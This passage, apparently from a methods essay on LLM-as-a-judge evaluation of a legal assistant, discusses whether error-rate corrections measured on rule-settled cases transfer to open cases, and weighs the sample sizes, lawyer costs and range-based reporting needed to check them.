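With a rule reference, the designer can also test whether a correction transfers from one kind of case to another. The designer can measure the judge's error rates on cases that turn on the length of the tenancy, use them to correct its scores on cases that turn on the late-benefit clause, and compare the corrected scores with the program's verdicts. If the correction fails between two clauses of the same statute, relying on it for cases the rules do not cover would be rash. Success would be weaker evidence about those cases, because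 the rules settle both sets of test cases.

### Checking the transfer with lawyers

Defenders of anchoring can reply that the assumption is testable. Lawyers can grade a small random sample of answers to open cases, and the designer can compare the judge's error rates on those answers with its error rates on settled cases. If the rates match, the designer can keep the correction from settled cases, and if they don't, the designer can use the lawyers' grades as labels for prediction-powered inference.

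Afrin and Shihab give some support for this. An adjustment fitted on 16 labelled items from the new task had a harm rate of 9%, compared with 34% for one fitted on the old task. The two adjustments used different formulas, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap.

However, a check needs enough wrong answers to measure how often the judge rejects them. If 43 of 100 sampled answers are wrong and the judge rejects 40% of those, the margin of error is about 15 points, just narrow enough to rule out the 60% measured on settled cases. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the sample contains about ten wrong answers and the margin is 30 points. At that accuracy, lawyers would have to grade about 430 answers to find 43 wrong ones.

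Having two people grade 100 answers would cost about 300 dollars at the rate LexRubric paid its experts. Two lawyers who charge 200 dollars an hour and spend 15 minutes on each answer would cost 10,000 dollars. The designer can test a new judge on the same answers without new labels, but needs a new sample for a new assistant or another area of law. With three lawyers, the designer could also run the alternative annotator test on the open cases.

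The harder problem is that a check with 100 labels isn't precise enough. The correction from settled cases looked attractive because its margin of error could be as small as 0.7 points, but the check would miss most transfer errors of a few points. On the mathematics questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the judge's measured quality didn't differ significantly between the two models. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, when it was 0.3 points ahead.

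If repeated checks found that the judge's error rates were the same on open cases as on settled ones, for several assistants and several areas of law, a designer could reasonably rely on the correction for the next assistant and check it less often. Until then, it is more honest to report a range. If the judge rejects between 40% and 70% of wrong answers to open questions and still passes 95% of correct ones, its 80% pass rate means that between 57% and 77% of the answers are correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a related approach that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between groups of answers. Someone still has to decide how bad the judge could be on open cases, and only people who have graded some of them can do that.
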